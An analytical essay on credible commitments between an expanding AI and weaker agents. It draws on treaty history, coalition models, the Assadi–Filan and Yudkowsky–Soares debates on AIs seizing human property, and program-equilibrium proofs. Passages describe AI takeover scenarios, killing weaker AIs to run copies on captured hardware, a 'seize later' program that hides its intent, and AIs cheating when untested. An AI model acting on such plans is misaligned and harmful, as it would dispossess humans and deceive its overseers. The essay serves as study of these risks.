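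The evidence on real-world reputations is mixed. Treisman reports that researchers have found little support for the idea that a state that backs down once will look weak everywhere. Reputations seem to depend on the situation. That finding concerns threats, but if it also applies to promises, an expansionist could betray weak agents and still be trusted by strong ones. However, *Previous commitments & future promises* cites Gibler (2008), who found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances.

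### When seizure destroys what makes the holdings valuable

Some holdings are worth much less without their owner. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives the example of Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin gave up the policy within a few years. The seizures don't explain the whole collapse, since Russia was also suffering from a world war and a civil war, but they left people little reason to produce what the state would take. North's absolute ruler understood this problem too. Assadi also argues that AIs would avoid seizing property for fear of becoming the next targets.

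The loss from seizure has to be very large to protect a satisfied agent. Suppose the agent's holdings yield 0.4 units per period, and the expansionist gets 0.05 of those units through trade. If we ignore the cost of war, the expansionist gains by seizing the holdings unless seizure destroys at least seven-eighths of the yield. The satisfied agent could make itself safer by trading more. If it gave the expansionist 0.2 units per period, destroying half of the yield would be enough to make seizure unprofitable, but the agent would be giving up half of its output to protect the rest.

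The expansionist's reasons to keep its word also depend largely on what the holdings are. Computing hardware, energy and money would mostly keep their value if seized, but skill is harder to take. Baliga and Sjöström discuss a country whose wealth lies in its engineers, and note that a conqueror gains this wealth only if it can put them to productive work. A satisfied agent that did something the expansionist could not do for itself would have similar protection until the expansionist learned to do the work. That is likely to happen sooner if the expansionist is improving quickly.

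A satisfied agent might also set its machines to erase themselves if anyone seized them. The threat is fairly believable, because an agent that has already lost its holdings loses little more by destroying them. But an expansionist that takes a little at a time is harder to deter. If the agent could respond to a small theft only by destroying everything, it would probably tolerate the theft. The mechanism would need to destroy each piece separately as the expansionist took it.

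### What conquerors did with their promises

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) studies expansion by steps too small to provoke a major war. He argues that such steps appeal most to a state when its rival would lose a lot by retaliating and would find the step hard to reverse, when the state itself would lose little by taking the step, when it can calm its rival's fear of further steps, and when it expects further gains. A guarantee is one way to calm that fear, so an expansionist has most reason to offer one when it plans to expand further.

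The United States took Florida from Spain in this way. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in West Florida, and after rebels captured the fort at Baton Rouge he annexed the surrounding district. Mobile surrendered to the United States in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, and President James Monroe maintained that Jackson had exceeded his orders. Spain could not risk a war, because rebellions were already breaking up the rest of its empire.

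Spain gave up Florida in 1819, in a treaty that also fixed the border between the United States and Spanish Mexico. Spanish leaders had come to see a firm border as the most valuable concession they could realistically get. According to Maass, the American leaders who agreed to it knew their country would probably violate it sooner or later. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated the treaty, told his envoy to ask newly independent Mexico about moving the border. The United States eventually annexed everything from Texas to California.

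Maass finds the same methods in Russia's recent expansion. Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in 2008, and its occupying troops became known locally for moving border fences forward at night. Russia met almost no retaliation. In 2014 it annexed Crimea, although it had promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. The United States and the European Union responded with sanctions. Russia's prime minister later estimated that these had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. Maass thinks President Vladimir Putin probably expected some such punishment and considered Crimea worth it. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine.

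Other states were watching in 2014 and punished Russia, but the punishment was too light to save Crimea. Maass chose both cases because they fit his model closely, so they show how small steps can work but not how often expansionists take them.

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from US treaties with the Cherokee and other Native American nations. In the 1830s the government forced the Cherokee off lands that treaties had promised them and sent them west to what is now Oklahoma. Yudkowsky and Soares treat such removals as betrayals in the last round of a game, because the colonists no longer had anything to fear from the people they had made promises to and had no spotless reputation to protect.

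Assadi thinks removing the Cherokee was a costly mistake. President Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy had encouraged Native Americans to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up most of it without great harm. In Assadi's view, this worked well for the Cherokee until President Jackson abandoned it, both out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other Native nations then found American offers harder to believe, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

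If Assadi is right, breaking the promise hurt the side that broke it, but this did not help the Cherokee. A guarantee can fail because its maker misjudges its own interests or cannot control those who act in its name. An AI expansionist might make fewer such mistakes. But even the policy Assadi prefers would have left the Cherokee with only a fraction of their land. That policy is closer to the slow taking in Fearon's model than to a promise to leave someone's holdings alone.

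India's history also supports both readings. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company backed Mir Jafar, a military commander, to become Nawab of Bengal. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the Company soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. Assadi points out that the British never confiscated all the property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The two accounts are compatible because Indian rulers could lose their power and still keep much of their wealth. But this is less reassuring for an AI agent whose holdings are computing hardware and energy, since these are also the source of its power.

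The conquered peoples who kept the most were often useful to their conquerors. Britain annexed several princely states in the years before the Indian rebellion of 1857. Some princes helped the British during the rebellion, and afterward the Crown promised to respect its treaties with the princes. It largely left them in place as a cheap way to govern much of the country. In Mexico, the people of Tlaxcala fought beside Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, and under Spanish rule they kept their own government and much of their land. The settlers who moved into Cherokee country, by contrast, wanted the land and had little need for the Cherokee themselves.

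Assadi also argues that conquerors tend to take more when they are far more advanced than the people they conquer. His clearest example of a total seizure that served the conqueror's interests is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the British found a small, long-isolated population with no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many of the Tasmanians in a brief war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that AIs would be more likely to seize human property if a powerful and separate society of AIs appeared suddenly, and less likely if many different AIs joined the existing economy gradually.

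His pattern is bad news for a satisfied agent whose neighbour keeps growing, because the gap between them widens after the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some colonial powers mostly kept their agreements and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. But they attribute much of this to human feelings about honour, which an AI might lack. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI without such feelings would keep its word out of self-interest.

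### How often do states keep their promises?

Counting kept and broken treaties avoids picking convenient examples, though most such counts cover military alliances. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds reports that states honour their alliance commitments in war about 75 per cent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of only 50 per cent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* puts the figure at about two-thirds over two centuries and finds that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those of more than two states.

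All three rates are well above the 25 per cent that a satisfied agent without allies would need, and the highest just exceeds the 73 per cent it would need with allies. But they are averages over every kind of ally. Leeds found that major powers break their commitments more often than other states, and that states are more likely to break them when their power changes. Both findings apply to the expansionist, which is a major power and expects its strength to change a great deal.

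The guarantee should be easier to keep on any given day than an alliance, because an ally usually has to go to war to keep its word, while the expansionist only has to leave someone alone. But the expansionist must keep the guarantee every day, and the temptation to break it grows as the expansionist gets stronger.

Non-aggression pacts are a closer match. Researchers disagree about whether these pacts reduce conflict, partly because they disagree about which treaties to count. Most treaties with that name date from between the two world wars. The Soviet Union signed the most, with twelve, followed by Nazi Germany, with six. Both wanted to change Europe's borders and had reason to keep their neighbours from uniting while they rearmed.

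Some of those neighbours accepted the pacts without expecting them to last. When Poland and Germany agreed in 1934 not to attack each other for ten years, the Polish leader Józef Piłsudski doubted that the peace would last five. He accepted the agreement because it gave Poland time, and Germany invaded in 1939.

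## Would a spared agent be the next target?

When an expansionist offers to spare one agent while taking from others, that agent has to consider who will be left to help it afterwards. If no one will be left, it may do better to fight now, alongside agents it has no other reason to support. Economists who study dictatorships have worked out when this reasoning holds an alliance together. Some writers on AI think it could also protect weak property owners, including humans, from much stronger AIs.

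### An alliance that depends on distrust

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of politics in which no promise is binding. It describes the inner circle of a dictatorship, where no court will punish a leader who turns on an ally. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can eliminate the rest, and the survivors can then turn on one another under the same rule. Those who remain at the end divide everything in proportion to their power. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) restates the model and specifies that survivors also divide the power of anyone they eliminate in proportion to their own, so an elimination never changes which of the survivors is stronger.

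A winning coalition is a set of members with more than half of the power of everyone still present. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing. Because this definition is recursive, we start with the smallest case. A single agent is self-enforcing because it has no partner to turn on it. A pair is not self-enforcing because the stronger partner can eliminate the weaker. A group of three is self-enforcing if no member outweighs the other two combined. Two of them could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger could then eliminate it.

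Suppose four agents named Three, Four, Five and Ten have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Their total power is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win.

| Coalition | Combined power | What happens after it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ten and any one other | 13 to 15 | Ten eliminates its partner |
| Ten and any two others | 17 to 19 | Ten outweighs both partners combined and eliminates them |
| Three, Four and Five | 12 | No member can safely turn on another |

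Ten could win with any one partner, but none of the three weaker agents will help it, because the helper would be its next target. Instead, the three unite and eliminate Ten.

The strongest agent does not always lose. In one example, four agents have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. Two, Four and Seven have 13 between them and could defeat Ten. But Seven is stronger than Two and Four combined and would then eliminate them both, so they refuse to join it. Four, Seven and Ten can work together, because Ten is slightly weaker than its two partners combined. They eliminate Two and stop there.

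The example with one expansionist holding 40 units and three satisfied agents holding 20 each is close to the first case. Once the expansionist gains one more unit, it outweighs any two of the others combined, so two agents who joined it would be no safer than one. The three satisfied agents have 60 units together, and none of them outweighs the other two combined. If nobody could make a binding promise, the model predicts that these three would unite and eliminate the expansionist.

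Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin illustrated their model with the Soviet leadership around the time of Stalin's death in 1953. They gave Khrushchev a power of 3, Malenkov 4, Bulganin 5, Beria 10 and Stalin 20. The other four together outweighed Stalin by 22 to 20. But if they had removed him, Beria would have been the next target, because the remaining three outweighed him by 12 to 10. Beria therefore had a reason to leave Stalin in place. Nobody could safely help Stalin against the others either, because he outweighed any three of them. When Stalin died, the other four were left with the powers in the first example, and the three weakest removed Beria.

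These powers are illustrative, so the story shows how the model works but doesn't test it. The model also implies that the last three men would leave one another alone, but by 1958 Khrushchev, the weakest of the five in the illustration, had forced Malenkov and Bulganin out of office. The model can explain this only if their relative power changed after 1953, and an expansionist's relative power is also likely to change.

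Egorov and Sonin cite research that found that ruling coalitions in African autocracies are fairly large and include ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This is consistent with the strongest faction being unable to take everything, but it doesn't show that fear of being the next target is the reason.

### How a binding promise could break the alliance

Suppose that Ten, in the first example, finds a way to bind itself. The 2008 model rules this out, so what follows is an inference from the model's numbers, not one of its results.

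Agent Ten promises never to eliminate agent Three. Together they have 13 of the 22 units of power, enough to eliminate Four and Five. Three had refused this coalition only because Ten, the stronger partner, could eliminate it once the two were alone, and a binding promise removes that danger. Credible promises can therefore break up an alliance that formed because no agent could make such promises.

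If Three stands aside, Four and Five have 9 between them against Ten's 10. Ten also has more than the remaining two combined if Four or Five stands aside instead. The guarantee only requires an agent to stand aside, not to fight for Ten.

How much Ten must offer depends on what Three wants. If the weaker agents win, Three receives 3/12 of everything, or 25 per cent. Its proportional share in a coalition with Ten would be 3/13, or about 23 per cent, so an agent that values every unit equally would want slightly more than that to change sides. If Three is a satisfied agent that needs only its original 3/22, or about 14 per cent, it will have enough in either coalition. Ten can promise it that much and keep the remaining 86 per cent.

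A satisfied Three might still prefer the alliance, depending on what it expects Four and Five to do. In the model, the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting. If Three can rely on both of them, the alliance is certain to protect its holdings, and Ten's promise would have to be perfectly reliable to be as good. If Three expects one of them to accept Ten's offer, it should also expect the alliance to fail, and even a doubtful promise is better than none. Four and Five can reason the same way, so each has a reason to accept before the others do. If the weaker agents trust one another less than they trust Ten, the offer might therefore succeed even though none of them trusts Ten very much.

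Satisfied agents do have an advantage that the model leaves out. Every agent in the model wants a larger share, which is why Seven would turn on Two and Four. A satisfied Seven would gain nothing by doing so. If Two, Four and Seven were all satisfied, they could unite against Ten, which the model's more ambitious agents could not do. But each would have to be sure that the others were not ambitious agents biding their time, and Ten could try to break up the alliance by making them less sure.

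Growth also matters in the second example. Four and Seven can safely join Ten because together they outweigh it by 11 to 10. If Ten kept all of Two's power for itself, it would have 12 and could eliminate them both. The model prevents this by having survivors divide the spoils in proportion. Satisfied agents would have to take their share to stay safe, even though they have no other use for it.

### Would AIs protect property because each fears being next?

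Fear of being next doesn't protect everyone in the 2008 model. If all the agents are equally powerful, the group is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 or 15. Seven agents leave one another alone because any majority that removed the rest would then remove some of its own members, who therefore refuse to take part. But in a group of eight, seven agents can remove the eighth and stop there, because a group of seven is stable.

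Assadi describes a future in which AIs no longer need human labour and humans live on their investments. AIs could then take human property easily, but he argues that they would hold back because each would worry about becoming the next victim. He thinks AIs in a modern economy could seldom be confident that the taking would stop.

He illustrates this with Alaska, where the property that the federal government does not own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights through a constitutional amendment, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main deterrent is that people in every state would see that they could lose their own property in the same way, and would work and invest less. Even those who kept their property would then find less to buy with it.

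Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a rule that each agent follows because it expects the others to. He thinks this rule can survive without goodwill or equal strength between the parties. He also doubts that it depends on a human instinct. Hunter-gatherer groups often require a skilled hunter to share his kill, and some have murdered hunters who refused.

If he is right, the rule could restrain an expansionist. He considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might like to own the whole world, but it could also work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. If it could not overthrow everyone else alone, it would have to weigh the paperclips it could expect from a risky revolution against those it could safely buy.

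The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who will respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves. But the robots might apply a separate law to humans.

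Daniel Filan questioned Guive Assadi about this possibility in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Filan's podcast. Assadi asked him to imagine humans as the least capable group, followed by "A" AIs, more capable "B" AIs and the most capable "C" AIs. If the stronger AIs took everything from the humans, the A AIs would see that they might be next. Filan replied that the stronger AIs would have an obvious place to stop, because the A AIs would still be doing useful work and the humans would not. The stronger AIs could limit themselves to taking from those who produced nothing. As with the agents whose powers were 4, 7 and 10, they could eliminate the weakest without threatening one another.

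Assadi answered that the A AIs would also become obsolete one day, while still owning the property they had earned. If the others had already set a precedent of robbing anyone who was no longer useful, the A AIs would then be in the same position as the humans. An AI that planned to stop working and enjoy its wealth would have the same worry. Filan thought it plausible that new AIs would keep overtaking old ones for a long time, but he could also imagine progress eventually reaching its limit, leaving the best AIs with no successors to fear.

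Assadi thinks the weaker AIs that work for even those AIs might restrain them. If the weaker AIs feared for their property, they might together refuse to work or demand higher wages. Filan then supposed that the best AIs made up 60 per cent of the workforce and the weaker AIs 40 per cent. The best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors have never had this option. The other states could seize Alaska, for example, but not fill it with copies of their most productive citizens.

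Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their own data centres before anyone captured them, much as a satisfied agent might set its machines to erase themselves. He thinks this threat would be stronger than a similar one from landowners, because computers are easier to ruin than land. Filan pointed out that owners would protect computers better if they became more valuable, and neither thought the question was settled. Assadi also replied that an economy may always need small, cheap AIs for simple tasks, so anyone who killed the existing ones would have to build more. But this offers an existing AI little protection, because its attacker could build replacements that owned nothing.

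Filan also worried that one theft could set off others. He supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing someone's property, and that the first seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance of a first seizure is about 39 per cent. With 200, it is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system.

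His suggestion matters a great deal for the guarantee. Fear of being next may not stop every potential thief, but it gives other agents a reason to step in. A satisfied agent that accepts the guarantee agrees not to step in.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI can do everything it needs by itself, because it would have nobody to fear. Around the start of 2026, he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 per cent. But an expansionist could escape the fear of retaliation by surpassing only the agents that have not agreed to stand aside.

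### Where would the AIs draw the line?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another of their book's online supplements. They think there may never be a society of competing AIs. One AI might take an early lead and keep it, or several might combine their goals in a single successor. Even if many AIs did need property rights, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for those rights to cover humans.

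Some argue that an AI could take human property without making other AIs feel threatened, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. All the AIs would have a reason to prefer excluding humans in this way, because respecting human claims would leave most of the Earth in human hands.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make every important decision. They claim that the mice would not keep control for long, but they don't say they know how or when the human residents would take it.

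Assadi replies to such comparisons that people cannot make deals with animals. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can explain an offer to them. Humans can understand trade, and he thinks that is enough even if AIs develop forms of cooperation that humans can't follow. A man who sells ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon organises its business, but Amazon doesn't take his stall. Assadi thinks it matters that both grew up within the same system of property.

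Filan objected that many animals have some understanding of not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that they might one day live among AIs that had learned from how humans treated weaker creatures. Filan noted that people who work on AI risk have considered it, and his impression was that most of them still eat meat. This is weak evidence against Assadi, but it suggests that even people who can imagine being next may not change how they treat weaker creatures.

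Assadi also doubts that AIs would unite against humans. He expects many kinds of AI to work in organisations that include humans, and he sees no strong reason for a conflict to divide them neatly by type. If AIs instead protected only those who were good enough at cooperating, they would have to set a minimum standard. AIs that barely met it would have reason to worry that the others might later raise it.

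The two sides are partly describing different rules about whom to spare. An AI will never become a human, so AIs need not fear a rule that leaves only humans unprotected. A rule based on ability is more threatening to them, because an AI that is capable today may be among the least capable in a few years. Assadi's argument is much stronger against this second kind of rule. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs could adopt the first kind without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't show that they would.

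### What changes when the potential victim is an AI?

A satisfied AI agent starts in a better position than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to exclude humans partly because humans could not put up much of a fight. An agent with 20 of the world's 100 units can fight, and its support may decide who wins. Any rule that protected AIs but not humans would also cover it.

A satisfied agent may not stay in a strong position, however, because it has little reason to keep improving once it can meet its goals, while an expansionist always has a reason to. The satisfied agent could come to resemble Assadi's obsolete AIs, which own property but no longer do anything that others need. Other satisfied agents would share its interest in protecting such owners, but the expansionist would not, because it never plans to stop growing and live on what it has.

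The expansionist could also create its own distinction by guaranteeing the holdings of some agents and not others. If the guarantee were credible, an agent that had one could watch the expansionist rob a neighbour without expecting to be next. The guarantee would remove that agent's fear, just as Ten's promise removed Three's reason to join Four and Five.

Agents that could inspect one another's minds would rely less on such comparisons. Assadi says that his argument still applies if AIs have to predict one another's behaviour from what they have done in the past. In that case, a theft from one agent gives the others reason to think they could be next. But if a satisfied agent could examine the expansionist's intentions directly, it could find out whether it was also a target.

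Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to check one another's honesty in this way, or redesign themselves to make the check easier. Assadi doubts this because neural networks are so hard to understand. Even if inspection is possible, the weaker agent must be skilled enough to notice when the stronger one is deceiving it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would almost certainly lack that skill. A satisfied agent might have it at first but lose it if the expansionist became too capable for the satisfied agent to understand.

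## What could agents that read each other's code promise?

Suppose each agent acts through a computer program and shows the others the program's code before anyone moves. A satisfied agent then doesn't have to guess what the expansionist intends, because it can read the instructions that will decide what the expansionist does once it is stronger.

### The guarantee as a trust game

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who then decides whether to honour that trust. Here the satisfied agent first chooses whether to stand aside or fight. If it stands aside, the expansionist grows and then either spares the satisfied agent's holdings or seizes them. The table gives the payoffs from the earlier worked example, with each agent's payoff on its own scale.

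| What happens | Satisfied agent | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| The satisfied agent fights, without allies | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| The satisfied agent fights, with allies | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| It stands aside and the expansionist spares it | 10 | 6 |
| It stands aside and the expansionist seizes | 1.72 | 9.31 |

If the promise is only words, the commitment problem returns. The expansionist would get 9.31 by seizing and 6 by sparing, so the satisfied agent expects it to seize. The satisfied agent therefore fights, because it gets 3.8 by fighting and would get 1.72 if it let the expansionist seize its holdings.

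Now suppose the expansionist hands over a program that always spares, and the satisfied agent can verify that this program will make the later decision. Standing aside is then worth 10 to the satisfied agent, so it does. The expansionist could not have got 9.31 by keeping the option to seize, because an agent that foresaw the seizure would not have stood aside. By binding itself, the expansionist gains only 0.2 if the satisfied agent has no allies, and 4.2 if the satisfied agent has allies.

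Reading another agent's code takes effort, so an agent may be tempted to skip it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe a saver, Alice, who can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. The AI could earn $50,000 for her and the company to share, or it could steal everything. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox to see what it would do, provided that the AI can't react to being tested. The company would never cheat if she always paid for the test, which would make the test a waste of money, but it would always cheat if she never paid. In the equilibrium where they do business, she tests five times in six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time.

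The guarantee works the same way. If checking reduced the satisfied agent's payoff by 0.1 and the agent had no allies, the expansionist would submit a seizing program about 5 per cent of the time, and the agent would check 94 per cent of the time. With allies, the figures fall to under 2 per cent and 44 per cent, because the expansionist loses much more if the agent catches it. Halving the reduction in payoff would halve how often the expansionist cheats, but wouldn't make the agent check more often.

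### A program that cooperates only with its copy

If the expansionist can see whether the satisfied agent has stood aside, only the satisfied agent needs to read code. But a satisfied agent might secretly send machines to the balancers. Each agent then has to decide without seeing what the other has done, and the problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

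Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by replacing its own while the others keep theirs. His simplest example is a program that both players submit:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
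```

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. The players therefore have a reason to cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

Identical text is a very strict test, however. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the two programs would defect if one contained an extra comment that does nothing, or if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. The players could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but they would have to foresee every program that belonged on it. An expansionist that kept improving its own software would fail the test after its first update.

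A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid this by having a small chance of cooperating without running the other program. If that chance is 5 per cent, the chain ends after 20 steps on average. With three players, however, each copy has to run two others unless it cooperates straight away. It therefore starts 1.9 new copies on average, and the number of copies can grow without limit. In the four-agent world, the copies would multiply even faster.

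### How two programs can prove that they will cooperate

Another approach is to look for a proof. A proof here is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so that a machine can check it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a version that limits the length of the proofs it considers:

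```
search for a proof, up to k characters long, that
    the other program cooperates with this one
if the search finds one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The search finds a proof of cooperation when the other program always cooperates and *k* is large enough. It finds none when the other program always defects, because sound rules never prove a false claim. Soundness also means that no opponent can exploit the searching program, since it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other will too.

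When two such programs meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is harder to foresee, because each program's search for a proof seems to depend on the outcome of the other's. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can show that a claim would be true if it had a proof. Then, by the theorem, the system can prove the claim. Here the claim is "both programs cooperate." If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. The condition of the theorem holds, so the proof exists.

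The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "If *S* has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one.
2. *S* says that if it has a proof, both programs cooperate. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.
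4. We have now shown that if *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is just what *S* says, so we have proved *S*.
5. Since *S* has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to go first, and the argument doesn't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but Critch proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

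The two programs don't have to share any text. Barasz and colleagues write *A* for "the first program cooperates" and *B* for "the second program cooperates." A proof of *A* would make the second program cooperate, and a proof of *B* would make the first cooperate. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would therefore make both cooperate, so "*A* and *B*" would be true if it had a proof. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" does have a proof, so both programs cooperate.

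Critch and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They left open what happens when one of these programs meets a cautious one, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the cautious program defects while the other cooperates. A satisfied agent should therefore not stand aside merely because it has found no proof that the other agent will betray it.

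Searching every possible text for a proof would take far too long, but checking a proof is much faster than finding one. Critch and colleagues note that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. The expansionist could supply the proof along with its program, so the satisfied agent would only have to check it.

### Tracing a conditional guarantee

We can now write the guarantee as a program for the expansionist:

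```
GUARANTEE(partner):
    search for a proof, up to k characters long, that
        partner stands aside when it reads GUARANTEE
    if the search finds one:
        spare partner's holdings in every later period
    otherwise:
        treat partner as an opponent
```

The satisfied agent submits a program of its own:

```
ACCEPT(expansionist):
    search for a proof, up to k characters long, that
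        expansionist spares my holdings in every later period
        when it reads ACCEPT
    if the search finds one:
        stand aside
    otherwise:
        join the balancers
```

When GUARANTEE meets ACCEPT, the expansionist will spare the satisfied agent if it finds a proof that the agent will stand aside, and the satisfied agent will stand aside if it finds a proof that it will be spared. This is the same pattern as *A* and *B*, so both proof searches succeed, and the satisfied agent stands aside and keeps its holdings.

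Suppose the partner instead submits a program that appears to stand aside but contains a few lines that send machines to the balancers. If "stands aside" includes sending no help, the claim that GUARANTEE tries to prove is false, so its search fails and the partner gains nothing by hiding the help. If the definition rules out only open fighting, GUARANTEE finds its proof and spares an agent that is helping the balancers.

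Critch and colleagues point out that programs of this kind cooperate only when they can verify that the other agent will cooperate, so they may treat an agent whose code is hard to follow as an enemy even if it would have cooperated. The satisfied agent therefore has to make its code readable, which may reveal how it would defend itself.

Now suppose ACCEPT meets an expansionist with a different program:

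```
SEIZE_LATER(partner):
    while my chance of winning is below 0.9:
        leave partner's holdings alone
    after that:
        seize partner's holdings
```

ACCEPT searches for a proof that the expansionist will spare the satisfied agent's holdings in every later period. No such proof exists, so the satisfied agent joins the balancers while the expansionist can still lose. If ACCEPT had searched only for a proof about the next period, it would have found one, and the satisfied agent would not have joined. The claim to be proved must also cover any program the expansionist might later install in place of its current one, and any new agent it might build to seize the holdings.

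Small changes in wording can ruin such a program. A satisfied agent might reasonably want to fight if standing aside would lead the expansionist to seize its holdings, so suppose its program searches for a proof of "if I stand aside, the expansionist seizes" and fights if it finds one. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof would make the program fight, which would make "I stand aside" false and the statement true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so the agent fights everyone, including an expansionist that was certain to spare it. Critch and colleagues had given an example in which a program of this form cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that such a program never cooperates once its search is long enough.

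The reverse condition does work. A program can look for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates" and cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit either one.

GUARANTEE spares even an agent that would have stood aside for anyone. Such an agent gives the expansionist no reason to spare it, so the expansionist may also want a tougher program. Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An expansionist using this rule would seize the holdings of an agent that stood aside unconditionally. ACCEPT should meet the second condition, because it would fight an expansionist that was certain to seize.

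PrudentBot cooperates with programs like ACCEPT when there is no limit on the length of proofs, but whether it does so with a limit is unknown. It would have to prove that its opponent fails to find a proof when facing a program that always defects, and PrudentBot's proof of this may exceed the limit. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem about how long such proofs must be. If they are too long, the two programs defect against each other, even though each would have cooperated if it had been able to complete the necessary proof about the other.

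### When agents can see only part of the code

All of these results assume that each agent can read the other's exact program and reason about it. But the parameters of neural networks are incomprehensible to other agents, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). An agent might instead know only how another behaves in tests, or which family of models it belongs to.

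Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities instead of its opponent's code. A program might receive, for example, a 70 per cent probability that its opponent is one program and a 30 per cent probability that it is another. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if their identity were certain, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. They measure transparency, from 0 to 1, as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

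They tested eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. With full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11 times in 18 and each gets 1.5 on average. The cautious proof-searching program was the only one that both players used at least some of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

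They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. With full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, the result depended on whether transparency reached a threshold:

| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 with signals about behaviour, 0.07 with signals about code |
| 0.8 | 0.48 with signals about behaviour |
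| 1 | 1 with either kind of signal |

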